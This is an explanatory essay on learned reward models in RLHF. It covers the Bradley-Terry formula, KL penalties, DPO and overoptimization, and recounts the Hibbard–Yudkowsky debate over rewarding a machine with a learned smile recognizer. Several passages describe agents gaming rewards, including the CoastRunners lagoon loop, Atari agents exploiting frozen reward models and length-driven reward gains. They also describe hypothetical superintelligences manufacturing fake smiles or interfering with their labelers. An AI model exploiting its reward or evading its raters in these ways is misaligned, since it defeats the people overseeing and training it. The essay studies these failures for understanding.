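# Learned reward models: between coded objectives and learned concepts

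## How human comparisons become a reward for training

A reward model is a neural network that takes in an AI system's output and returns a single number, a prediction of how well people would like that output. Engineers train the network on many thousands of comparisons, in each of which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. The number then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things out and an algorithm makes whatever earned more reward more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used it to turn a text-completing language model into ChatGPT in 2022.

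Early forecasts of AI risk often pictured a machine that would pursue a hand-written goal to the letter, against the evident intent of whoever wrote it. A reward model's content comes from people's judgments instead. But training pushes its score upward in much the same way as it would push up a hand-written one, so it isn't clear how much of the old worry applies to reward models.

### From two answers to a score

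*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A person asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replies "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another, GPT-4, replies that the president is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change. The person prefers GPT-4's answer.

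The training data for each comparison contains the question, the two answers and a label for the preferred one, but not the reason for the choice. The person may have preferred the second answer because it was right, because it was longer, or because it ended with a polite hedge.

Raters are asked to compare outputs rather than score them because people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Comparing is also less work than writing a good answer. But comparisons are still noisy, even when raters are carefully managed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They gave their paid raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room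 and sent regular feedback. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

To build the reward model, engineers usually start from a language model that has already learned to do the task. They remove the last layer, the one that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number. Call that number r(y), the score of answer y. (It depends on the question too, which the notation here leaves out.) At first the number means nothing. It gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used since 1952 to turn the results of paired contests into a ranking:

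P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks the first is 50%. If the first is ahead by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other. A gap of 1 in score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

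Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the training algorithm computes a loss, −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), and changes the network's weights slightly to lower it. If the untrained network gives the Zuma answer and the preferred Ramaphosa answer the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 1 higher, the loss falls to 0.31, and if it scores 1 lower, the loss rises to 1.31. Because the same weights score every answer, a change that helps with this pair also moves the scores of similar answers, which is how the network can score answers that no rater has seen.

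Only the differences between scores affect the predicted choices. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so engineers can put the zero wherever they like. Stiennon and colleagues put it at the average score of the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The gap between two scores measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much better it is. If nearly every rater finds one answer slightly better, the formula gives a large gap.

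The formula also assumes that all raters share the same preferences and differ only through random error. In its basic form, it implies that errors become vanishingly rare as the gap in reward grows, but real raters occasionally make mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore included a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Disagreement between raters who want different things is harder to correct for, and Liu and colleagues list it among the method's open statistical problems.

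### Two ways of raising the score

The AI system that engineers want to improve is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. π0 is the policy before optimization, usually a language model already trained on example answers, and π is the policy after optimization.

Reinforcement learning is one way to train the policy to get higher scores. The policy generates answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each adjustment small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used around 10,000 examples for initial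 fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. People don't have to rate the answers in that last stage because the reward model scores them instead.

The other way is best-of-n, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The system draws n answers to the same prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-n needs no training beyond the reward model and works on almost any language model, but it has to generate n answers for each one the user sees. It can only pick from what the policy already produces. An answer that the policy gives once in a thousand tries turns up among 16 draws less than 2% of the time.

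Both methods move the system's outputs away from those of π0, and researchers measure how far with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance. This is the average of ln(π(y)/π0(y)) over answers y sampled from the new policy π, measured in nats. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. A policy that always gives one answer, where the starting policy gave that answer once in a hundred tries, has moved ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, the distance is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, so moving far from π0 takes a very large number of samples. Reinforcement learning has no ceiling of that kind and can go much further.

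### The KL penalty

Going far is risky, because the reward model learned from answers of a certain sort and nobody has checked its scores on very different ones. The common remedy is to charge the policy for distance. Instead of the bare score, the training algorithm maximizes the average of

r(y) − λ·ln(π(y)/π0(y)),

which is the average score minus λ times the KL distance. The number λ sets the price of a nat. (Many papers write β or τ for it.) Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in its own training.

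One can solve this trade-off exactly. The policy that the penalized objective favors is

π(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)

The formula multiplies the probability that the starting policy gave to an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The penalized objective can be rearranged into a constant minus λ times the KL distance between π and the policy in the formula. A KL distance is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is highest only when π is the policy in the formula.

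The favored policy depends heavily on the size of λ. Suppose the starting policy names Zuma 75% of the time and Ramaphosa 25% of the time, and the reward model scores Ramaphosa higher by 1. The favored policy then names Ramaphosa 27% of the time if λ = 10, 48% if λ = 1, and 99.99% if λ = 0.1. A large λ keeps the favored policy close to the starting policy, with a slight tilt toward high-scoring answers. As λ shrinks toward zero, the favored policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however rarely the starting policy gave that answer, provided it gave it at all.

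Neither a large nor a small λ is safe in general. At λ = 1, the policy in this example still gives the wrong president more often than not, because the penalty preserves the starting policy's mistakes along with its strengths. A small λ fixes that if the reward model is right about which answer is best, and does damage if the reward model is wrong. The formula gives the favored policy, which actual training runs move toward but only approximate.

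The formula for the optimal policy can also be solved for the score, which gives r(y) = λ·ln(π(y)/π0(y)) up to a constant. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy on the comparisons in one step, with no separate reward model. It uses the same comparisons and makes the same assumptions about them.

The score is a stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers call the score being optimized the "proxy reward" and a better measure of what people want the "gold reward". Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward starts to fall.

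### From backflips to chat assistants

Learning a reward from human judgments is older than chatbots. Lambert traces it to TAMER, where people scored an agent's actions as it took them. Today's version goes back to Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, who applied it to simulated robots and Atari video games. Raters watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, typically within three to five seconds. With 700 such choices, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. After 5,500 choices, some agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level.

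In one demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which no score existed. It learned to land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. People can recognize a backflip, but as the researchers point out, it is unclear how anyone would write a formula that rewards one.

According to Lambert, a 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models from human preferences established much of the vocabulary, including the terms "reward model" and "KL distance". A year later, Stiennon and colleagues showed that the method could work well for summarizing, a task that is hard to define. Raters preferred summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries.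 Some of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Correcting for this lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred summaries from the larger feedback model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time.

In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from summarizing text to following instructions of all kinds. Later that year, OpenAI announced ChatGPT and said it had trained the model with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. Anthropic used RLHF for the early versions of its assistant Claude, and Meta used it for Llama 2.

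### Where learned reward models stand now

For a while RLHF was nearly all of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Lambert calls it "just one piece of post-training" in the November 2026 edition of his book. The newer piece, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has taken a growing share of the computing power. It uses a program to check whether an answer matches the known solution or code passes its tests. The program often returns just 1 or 0, and nobody has to estimate what people like. Liu and colleagues think such checks complement RLHF rather than replace it, because they only work where someone can verify the output objectively, and even there they don't cover helpfulness, safety or tone.

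A third source of reward, between the other two, is a judge model, a language model that scores outputs against a criterion written in ordinary language. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the common form, in which a rubric splits the quality of an answer into separate criteria, the judge assesses each one, and the training code combines the verdicts into one number. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but the result depends heavily on the judge's quality.

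In practice developers mix these. The Chinese company DeepSeek finished training its reasoning model R1 with a round that combined checkable problems and reward models for general preferences. The form of the reward model is also changing. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA used a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its verdict, whereas a Bradley-Terry model outputs only a score. NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning to reproduce known preference rankings and helpfulness ratings, using human preference data and a synthetic safety dataset. NVIDIA said it chose this kind of model because it generalizes better to new cases and so gives a policy less room to exploit its errors. Such a model differs from a judge model mainly in that its standard comes largely from people's choices rather than from a written criterion.

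In the latest recipes, developers divide the work further by training several specialist models, or teachers, each for a different capability, and then merging their skills into one model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses four stages for the larger of its two models, starting with imitation of examples, followed by verifiable rewards, specialist teachers, and the merger. The smaller model, Lightning, gets only the first two stages. Lambert counts nine teachers for one recent model and more than ten for others.

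The companies behind the most advanced models have not released the full details of their training, so outsiders can't tell how much that training relies on learned reward models. Human comparisons are still in use, however. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" first among the tasks paid workers do to help improve the company's models.

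## Which parts of a reward model are coded and which are learned

People write some parts of a reward model and a network learns the rest, so neither "coded" nor "learned" describes the whole model. For any objective, it helps to ask where its content comes from, what form it takes, how training uses it, and what happens in cases its makers didn't foresee.

### Five objectives compared

The simplest example is a game score. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress around the course. ROUGE, a slightly more complicated metric for summaries, counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a computer's summary shares with summaries written by people (*ROUGE*, 2004). Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check whether it gives the expected outputs. The table compares these three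 with a reward model and with a language model that someone asks in words to do a task.

| Objective | Where the content comes from | What form it takes | How training uses it | What happens in an unforeseen case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | The game's designers | A program | An algorithm pushes the number up | The same scoring rule applies |
| ROUGE | A researcher's counting rule, plus summaries that people wrote | A formula and a set of texts | An algorithm pushes the number up | Shared words earn credit, even in a bad summary |
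| Unit tests | A programmer's choice of inputs and expected outputs | A program | An algorithm pushes the pass rate up | Any code that gives the expected outputs passes |
| Reward model | Raters' choices, plus the text that the underlying language model learned from | Network weights | An algorithm pushes the number up | The network extrapolates from cases it has seen, well or badly |
| Language model asked in words | Text that people wrote, later training, and the request itself | Network weights and a sentence | No algorithm pushes up a score for this request | The model interprets the request, well or badly |

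Game scores, ROUGE and unit tests apply the same rule everywhere, including in situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that circled an isolated lagoon in the game CoastRunners, hitting targets repeatedly without finishing the race. The scoring rule had always awarded points for this, but the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such solutions as satisfying the letter of a reward while violating its spirit. ROUGE has a similar weakness. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), the model trained on ROUGE alone got the highest ROUGE scores but wrote the least readable summaries.

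By contrast, when someone asks a language model to summarize an article, the model relies on what it has learned about how people use such words, which includes a great deal that the request leaves out. It can still misinterpret the request. Its developer may also have used a reward model earlier to train how it responds to requests in general, so the last row of the table describes only the moment of asking.

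### Learned content, used like a game score

A reward model resembles a learned concept in that its content comes from examples. Engineers write the Bradley-Terry loss and the training program, but the same code could train a reward model for backflips, summaries or jokes, depending on the comparisons it is given. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argued that because networks had already learned fuzzy categories such as "cat" and "dog" from labeled examples, they could plausibly learn the fuzzy ideas needed to understand what a user wants. Some of those ideas may have no crisp definition.

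A robot experiment by Christiano and colleagues allows a rough comparison between a coded and a learned version of the same idea. The hand-written reward for a simulated four-legged robot included a bonus for staying upright. The researchers also asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and training on those choices worked significantly better than training on comparisons computed from the hand-written reward. They think this was because the instruction to raters was more useful than the simple hand-written bonus.

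The form is learned too, though the last step is simple. A language model turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, and the reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. According to Liu and colleagues, the list has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and 8,192 in the 70-billion version. Nobody chose what the entries represent, and many of the features behind them come from the language model's original training on text, so a reward model can draw on far more than the comparisons it is trained on. Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent that had already learned ideas such as fairness and cooperation might need much less feedback to learn what people want.

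In use, however, a reward model is much more like a game score. Christiano and colleagues write that once it has computed the rewards, a traditional reinforcement learning problem remains. The algorithm receives a number for each output, without the raters' reasons or any sign of how they would have judged that output. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating "what" to achieve from "how" to achieve it. One advantage they cite is that developers can plug a more capable agent into the same setup. But a more capable agent is also better at finding outputs that the reward model overrates.

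The reward that the algorithm maximizes usually includes a KL penalty, so it isn't purely learned. Engineers code the penalty and choose its weight, and it doesn't measure whether an answer is good.

The disagreement is about unforeseen cases. There is evidence that reward models can handle them. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model extrapolated from that feedback to score the rest, and its scores were good enough for the agent to learn most of the tasks.

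However, when the researchers gathered comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the volleys continued endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what counts as playing well. Leike and colleagues point out that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on. A defender of learned rewards can say that the network had a roughly correct idea of good play and needed more examples, while a critic can say that this is the same failure as in the lagoon example, and that it makes little difference whether the faulty rule came from a programmer or from data.

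### What raters like and what the task requires

A learned objective may be no closer to what people want than a coded one. In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He objected that it gives high scores to the kinds of answers raters seem to like, which is different from solving the problem correctly. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM* recounts his example of the Go program AlphaGo, which trained on whether it won. He asked readers to imagine training it on human preferences instead. People would compare pairs of board positions and pick the one they preferred, and after about 100,000 comparisons a network would imitate their taste.

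For Go, the coded objective is clearly better, because the rules define winning. The same is true of some programming tasks with thorough tests. But Karpathy also asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarizing an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question or telling a joke. A joke succeeds mostly if people like it, but being liked is only a small part of success for a medical answer, because a rater can easily like one that is wrong. So how much the "vibe check" matters depends on how much approval differs from success on the task, and on whether raters can tell the difference.

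### Mixed objectives and a reward model that measures length

Some objectives combine written rules with learned models. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) trained a summarizer with ROUGE and two additions. One gave extra credit for words that a learned classifier marked as important, and the other used a learned classifier to judge whether a summary followed logically from a reference text. ROUGE and the logic reward together did better than either alone on most of the automatic metrics. It makes more sense to ask the four questions about each part of the combined reward, since calling the whole reward "coded" because a program adds up the parts would be misleading. ROUGE's counting rule is at fault if the summarizer starts repeating words from the reference summaries, whereas the learned part is at fault if the summarizer finds false sentences that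 the logic classifier accepts.

A reward model can also learn from labels that a program produced. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used such labels in most of its experiments. A program chose between clips of gameplay based on the game's score, and a network learned from those choices. The network's weights were learned, but the objective they were trained to capture was coded. The researchers could therefore check the learned reward against the game's score.

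Length is a harder case. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets and asked how much of the policy's gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. For WebGPT, a set of human judgments about long answers to questions, only 2% of the gain remained. For technical questions from Stack Exchange, about 53% did. They then replaced the reward model with a formula,

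reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length, set at 156 tokens (words or pieces of words) for WebGPT. An answer of exactly 156 tokens earns 1, and an answer half that long earns 0.5. The KL penalty stayed in place. Simulated raters, which were language models standing in for people, preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On a dataset of conversations, the formula did slightly better than the reward model, 64% to 63%.

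The WebGPT reward model is learned, since nobody coded a reward for length and its scores also depend on other things. But a learned rule can still be crude, and the fact that the model was trained doesn't show that it learned the right concept. To the extent that its score follows length, it will reward a long, empty answer much as a hand-written length bonus would.

### Fixed and coded are different things

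Both coded and learned objectives can stay fixed or change during training. Most game scores are coded and fixed. Unit tests are also coded, but a programmer who notices a model cheating can add a test during a run. A reward model is learned, and engineers can either freeze it or keep training it on new comparisons.

Ibarz and colleagues tested how much freezing a reward model matters. In their normal procedure, the agent played, an annotator compared clips of its recent play, and the reward model learned from the new labels before the agent continued. They then took the finished reward model from the best run on each of nine Atari games, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The frozen model didn't help significantly in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. The new agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye,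 where its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed.

The frozen and retrained reward models were both learned, using the same kind of network and labels, so learning alone can't explain the difference between them. With retraining, an annotator could mark down a trick soon after the agent started using it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models, and they note that agents exploit hard-coded rewards too. They didn't test a hand-written reward that someone kept repairing during the run, which might also have done better than a fixed one. The experiment is therefore evidence for continued human attention more than for learned rewards.

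A retrained reward model is still a hybrid, because between updates the algorithm reinforces whatever the current version scores highly. But retraining can add unforeseen cases to the training data soon after they appear. It can therefore remedy exploitation, although it needs fresh labels.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the most awkward case because it has no separate reward model to classify. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read an answer's score off the policy itself, from how much more likely the policy has become to give that answer. With those scores, the Bradley-Terry loss for each comparison becomes

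−ln σ(λ·ln(π(winner)/π0(winner)) − λ·ln(π(loser)/π0(loser))).

Suppose again that the starting policy names Zuma 75% of the time and Ramaphosa 25% of the time, and that λ = 1. Before training changes the policy, both implied scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training brings the policy to 52% Zuma and 48% Ramaphosa, the gap between the scores is about 1 and the loss is 0.31, the same as for a separate reward model that scored Ramaphosa 1 point above Zuma. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a bigger adjustment when the implied ranking is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the implied scores can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a constant for each question.

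In DPO, the content still comes from human comparisons and is still stored in network weights, but these are now the policy's own. The big difference is that basic DPO trains on a list of existing answer pairs, without the policy generating new answers or a reward model scoring them. If overoptimization came only from a policy searching for answers that a separate reward model overrates, DPO should be free of it.

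*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarization, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings of the KL penalty. As the policies moved further from their starting point, summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, generally rose and then fell. With a loose penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The largest model trained with IPO, one of the related methods, showed little or no decline.

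The cause may differ from the one in ordinary RLHF. The comparisons cover a tiny share of the possible answers, and the loss doesn't directly constrain the others. In an example from the same paper, a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen C. If the three answers started out equally likely, a policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that always gives C, even though no comparison favors C.

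A policy trained with DPO also implies scores for responses, so it can serve as a reward model. It can score responses accurately even when it can't produce good ones itself. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a model on routes through a network of points, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, its implied scores were higher for the correct route than for an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but the model never produced a correct route when asked.

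*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that implied scores consistently ranked answers less accurately than separately trained reward models in tests of models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues traced the gap to the exact wording of the answers. The two kinds of reward model can share the same comparisons, loss and starting network, and differ only in how they compute the score. Yet the implied scores held up less well when the researchers paraphrased the answers or translated them into another language. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, they did as well as the separate reward models or better. Knowing that an objective came from human comparisons therefore isn't enough to predict how it will generalize to unforeseen cases, because a small design choice can change the result.

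### Is this only a difference of degree?

Someone might object that "hybrid" only names the middle of a range. ROUGE includes human judgment, because people wrote the summaries it compares against, and a reward model includes a lot of hand-written code. The results on length also suggest that a large network can do little more than a one-line formula would.

The objection is partly right, because there is no sharp line between coded and learned in content or form. A practical test is whether the makers wrote the scoring rule before they had the data, as they did with ROUGE. New reference summaries change the scores ROUGE gives but not its counting rule, while retraining a reward model on new comparisons changes the rule itself.

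How training uses an objective is less a matter of degree. A developer might use a reward model only to compare two finished systems, in which case no policy adapts to its mistakes. If the same network, with the same weights, is put inside a reinforcement learning loop, a policy moves toward whatever the reward model overrates. This pressure can be weak or strong, but it comes from the loop, so better raters wouldn't remove it.

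## The early dispute over a machine rewarded by a learned smile recognizer

The first detailed debate about learned rewards began long before anyone used one to train a chatbot, with *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a magazine column by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. His main critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky set out his objections most fully in *Magical Categories* (2008).

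### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard proposed a learned reward as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and that somebody has to judge how they apply. He worried that a machine governed by laws would take them literally and act like "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in the laws governing its behavior".

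Under the proposal, much of which resembles RLHF, relatively simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the complex machines were doing.

| Hibbard's design | Counterpart in RLHF | Main difference |
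|---|---|---|
| Simple machines learn to recognize happiness | A reward model learns from raters' comparisons | The recognizer observes people, while a reward model reads the AI system's output |
| Engineers hard-wire the recognizer into a stronger machine | Engineers freeze the reward model and train a policy against it | The stronger machine keeps its recognizer for good, while a policy usually stops receiving scores when training ends |
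| People's happiness reinforces the machine's behavior | High scores make similar answers more likely | The machine acts in the world at large, while a chatbot mostly answers prompts |
| The machine learns to predict future happiness and treats the predictions as values | The score predicts which answer a rater would choose | Raters usually judge the answer in front of them, not its long-term effects |

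Nothing in the column corresponds to the KL penalty, so nothing keeps the machine close to behavior that people have already seen and approved.

Hibbard did see one danger, that a machine maximizing average human happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. By 2006 his list of safeguards included counting the dead as maximally unhappy and giving unhappiness more weight than happiness (Hibbard, in the email *Re: Two draft papers*, 2006). These are hand-written rules added to a learned measure of happiness, so his design was a hybrid too.

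The main objection first came up on a mailing list in 2003. The email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes Yudkowsky's early version of it. Yudkowsky argued that a machine rewarded for happy faces, voices and body language could get its reward from a drug that made people euphoric, or from "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would seem to work until the machine had the power to make them.

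Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine uses a model of the world to predict long-term effects. He said that a baby at first loves its mother for touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and that these simple values gradually become connected to a rich picture of her. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that his model of the world never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

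The analogy shows that simple rewards can lead to rich values in at least one kind of learner, but not that a better model of the world changes what a machine gets rewarded for. In the 2001 design, the recognizer doesn't change as the machine's model of the world improves, and the better model can also help the machine predict what would raise the recognizer's output.

### What labeled examples leave open

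In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) quotes the passage that annoyed him most. In it, Yudkowsky asks whether a network trained on smiling faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category, and whether the galaxy would then "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

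Yudkowsky explains the worry with a story that he had heard in several versions, never traced to a source, and says "might or might not be fact". In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained a network on half of them. It classified the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

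The story isn't evidence if it never happened, but it illustrates the problem well. In the story, the researchers sensibly kept half of the photos for testing, which didn't help because those photos had the same flaw.

The general argument rests on counting the categories that fit a set of labeled pictures. With only four pixels, each black or white, there are 16 possible pictures. They can be sorted into "smile" and "not a smile" in 2^16 = 65,536 ways, each of which is a possible category. If someone labels 10 of the pictures, the other six can still go either way, so 2^6 = 64 categories fit all the labels. Each unlabeled picture is a smile in exactly half of those 64. In Yudkowsky's example, the picture is 256 pixels on each side, and the number of possible categories is 2 to the power of 2^65,536.

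How the network classifies a new case therefore depends on its inductive bias as well as the labels. Inductive bias is the network's tendency to learn some patterns rather than others that fit the examples equally well.

Yudkowsky imagines a machine that learns from three smiles, labeled positive, and from frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labeled negative. The machine becomes superintelligent and encounters a fourth smile, along with more frowns and cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. It could count only the fourth smile as positive or include the molecular smiley faces too, and both choices agree with every label it was given.

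Yudkowsky thinks people find it absurd to count the molecular faces as smiles because they know what they want the category for. Someone with a different purpose, such as sorting paintings, might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. New technology also creates cases that old examples can't cover. He mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. He argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would contain no information about whether switching it off was murder.

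But the counting argument shows only that a smile recognizer might accept molecular smiley faces, even if it succeeds on ordinary faces, and not that any particular network would. The same argument applies to cats, yet networks trained on labeled photos of cats can recognize new cats very well because their inductive bias suits the task. Yudkowsky himself writes that whether the recognizer would accept the molecular faces depends on how the AI performs induction. His prediction of disaster also requires that the machine search for cases the recognizer gets wrong and be able to bring them about.

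### Could a machine that smart make that mistake?

Hibbard thought the scenario was silly. In *Re: Two draft papers*, another email in the 2006 exchange, he wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than people, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he called the assumptions contradictory because they describe a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a human face.

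Yudkowsky answered in an email of 12 June 2006 that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any program can tell a tank photo from a forest photo by checking whether the pixels match. But nothing in the tank photo marks it as a positive example, because that depends on which category someone has in mind. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector, they could have used the same photos and labels, ended up with a tank detector, and complained that it was stupid.

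He adds that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if it had been given the same examples. This is plausible for a network trained on nothing else. But a modern reward model usually starts from a language model that has already learned much about how people use words like "smile", so its inductive bias is likely to be much closer to human categories.

In his best reply, three days later, Hibbard wrote that people broadly agree on how to classify things, which is how they know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He acknowledged that some cases are ambiguous, but said there is a clear consensus that a molecular smiley face isn't a human. He also accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize".

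This has held up well as a claim about what networks can learn. Language models have learned a great many human categories from human-written text, though researchers later disagreed about what networks trained on faces show.

But it doesn't rescue the 2001 design, which contains two separate systems. The stronger one could control a galaxy, but its reward comes from a simpler recognizer that engineers trained earlier. The stronger machine could correctly distinguish a molecular smiley face from a person and still be rewarded for making one. RLHF has the same structure, since a policy may be able to identify an answer as wrong even though the reward model scores it highly.

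Yudkowsky's first reply, on 6 June 2006, made a similar point about the code that defines a machine's goals. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so it doesn't receive the code for inspection and hand it back if something looks wrong. Knowing what the programmers wanted changes the machine's behavior only if something in its design makes it act on that knowledge.

Hibbard could still say that engineers should not hard-wire a recognizer until it is excellent. Waiting would reduce the risk, but they would need a way to check the recognizer on cases nobody had thought of.

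### A recognizer that keeps learning

Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was criticizing an old idea. In a 2004 paper, which he quoted in his first email, he had replaced the fixed recognizer with one that kept learning. One part of the system would learn to pick out humans and judge whether they were happy, and it would be rewarded when the people it currently counted as human agreed with its judgments. Another part would learn how to act and would be rewarded for happiness as the first part defined it. Hibbard thought this would be safer because the world would keep changing, especially under the influence of machine intelligence.

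The revision resembles today's practice of retraining a reward model on new comparisons. But Yudkowsky saw "no relevant difference" between the two versions, since the new design would still reward a machine for making tiny molecular speakers that played "Yes! Good job!"

He also thought that correction would come too late. A weak machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets a chance to label them as wrong. Once the machine is powerful enough to make them, a vast number of tiny smiles would outweigh the frowns of anyone who objects.

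The claim of "no relevant difference" is too strong for machines that people can still correct. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, agents persistently exploited frozen reward models but not retrained ones. Those agents had no way to interfere with the person labeling the clips, but Yudkowsky's objection is about a machine that can interfere with its labeler.

The 2004 design also has a circular step, because the people whose agreement corrects the recognizer are those it already classifies as human. If it began to classify something else as human, that thing's "agreement" would help confirm the mistake.

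### A perfect recognizer of the wrong thing

Yudkowsky argues that smiles would be the wrong target even if Hibbard had given the machine a category that covered every expression he would call a smile and nothing else. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but a superintelligent one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies of them.

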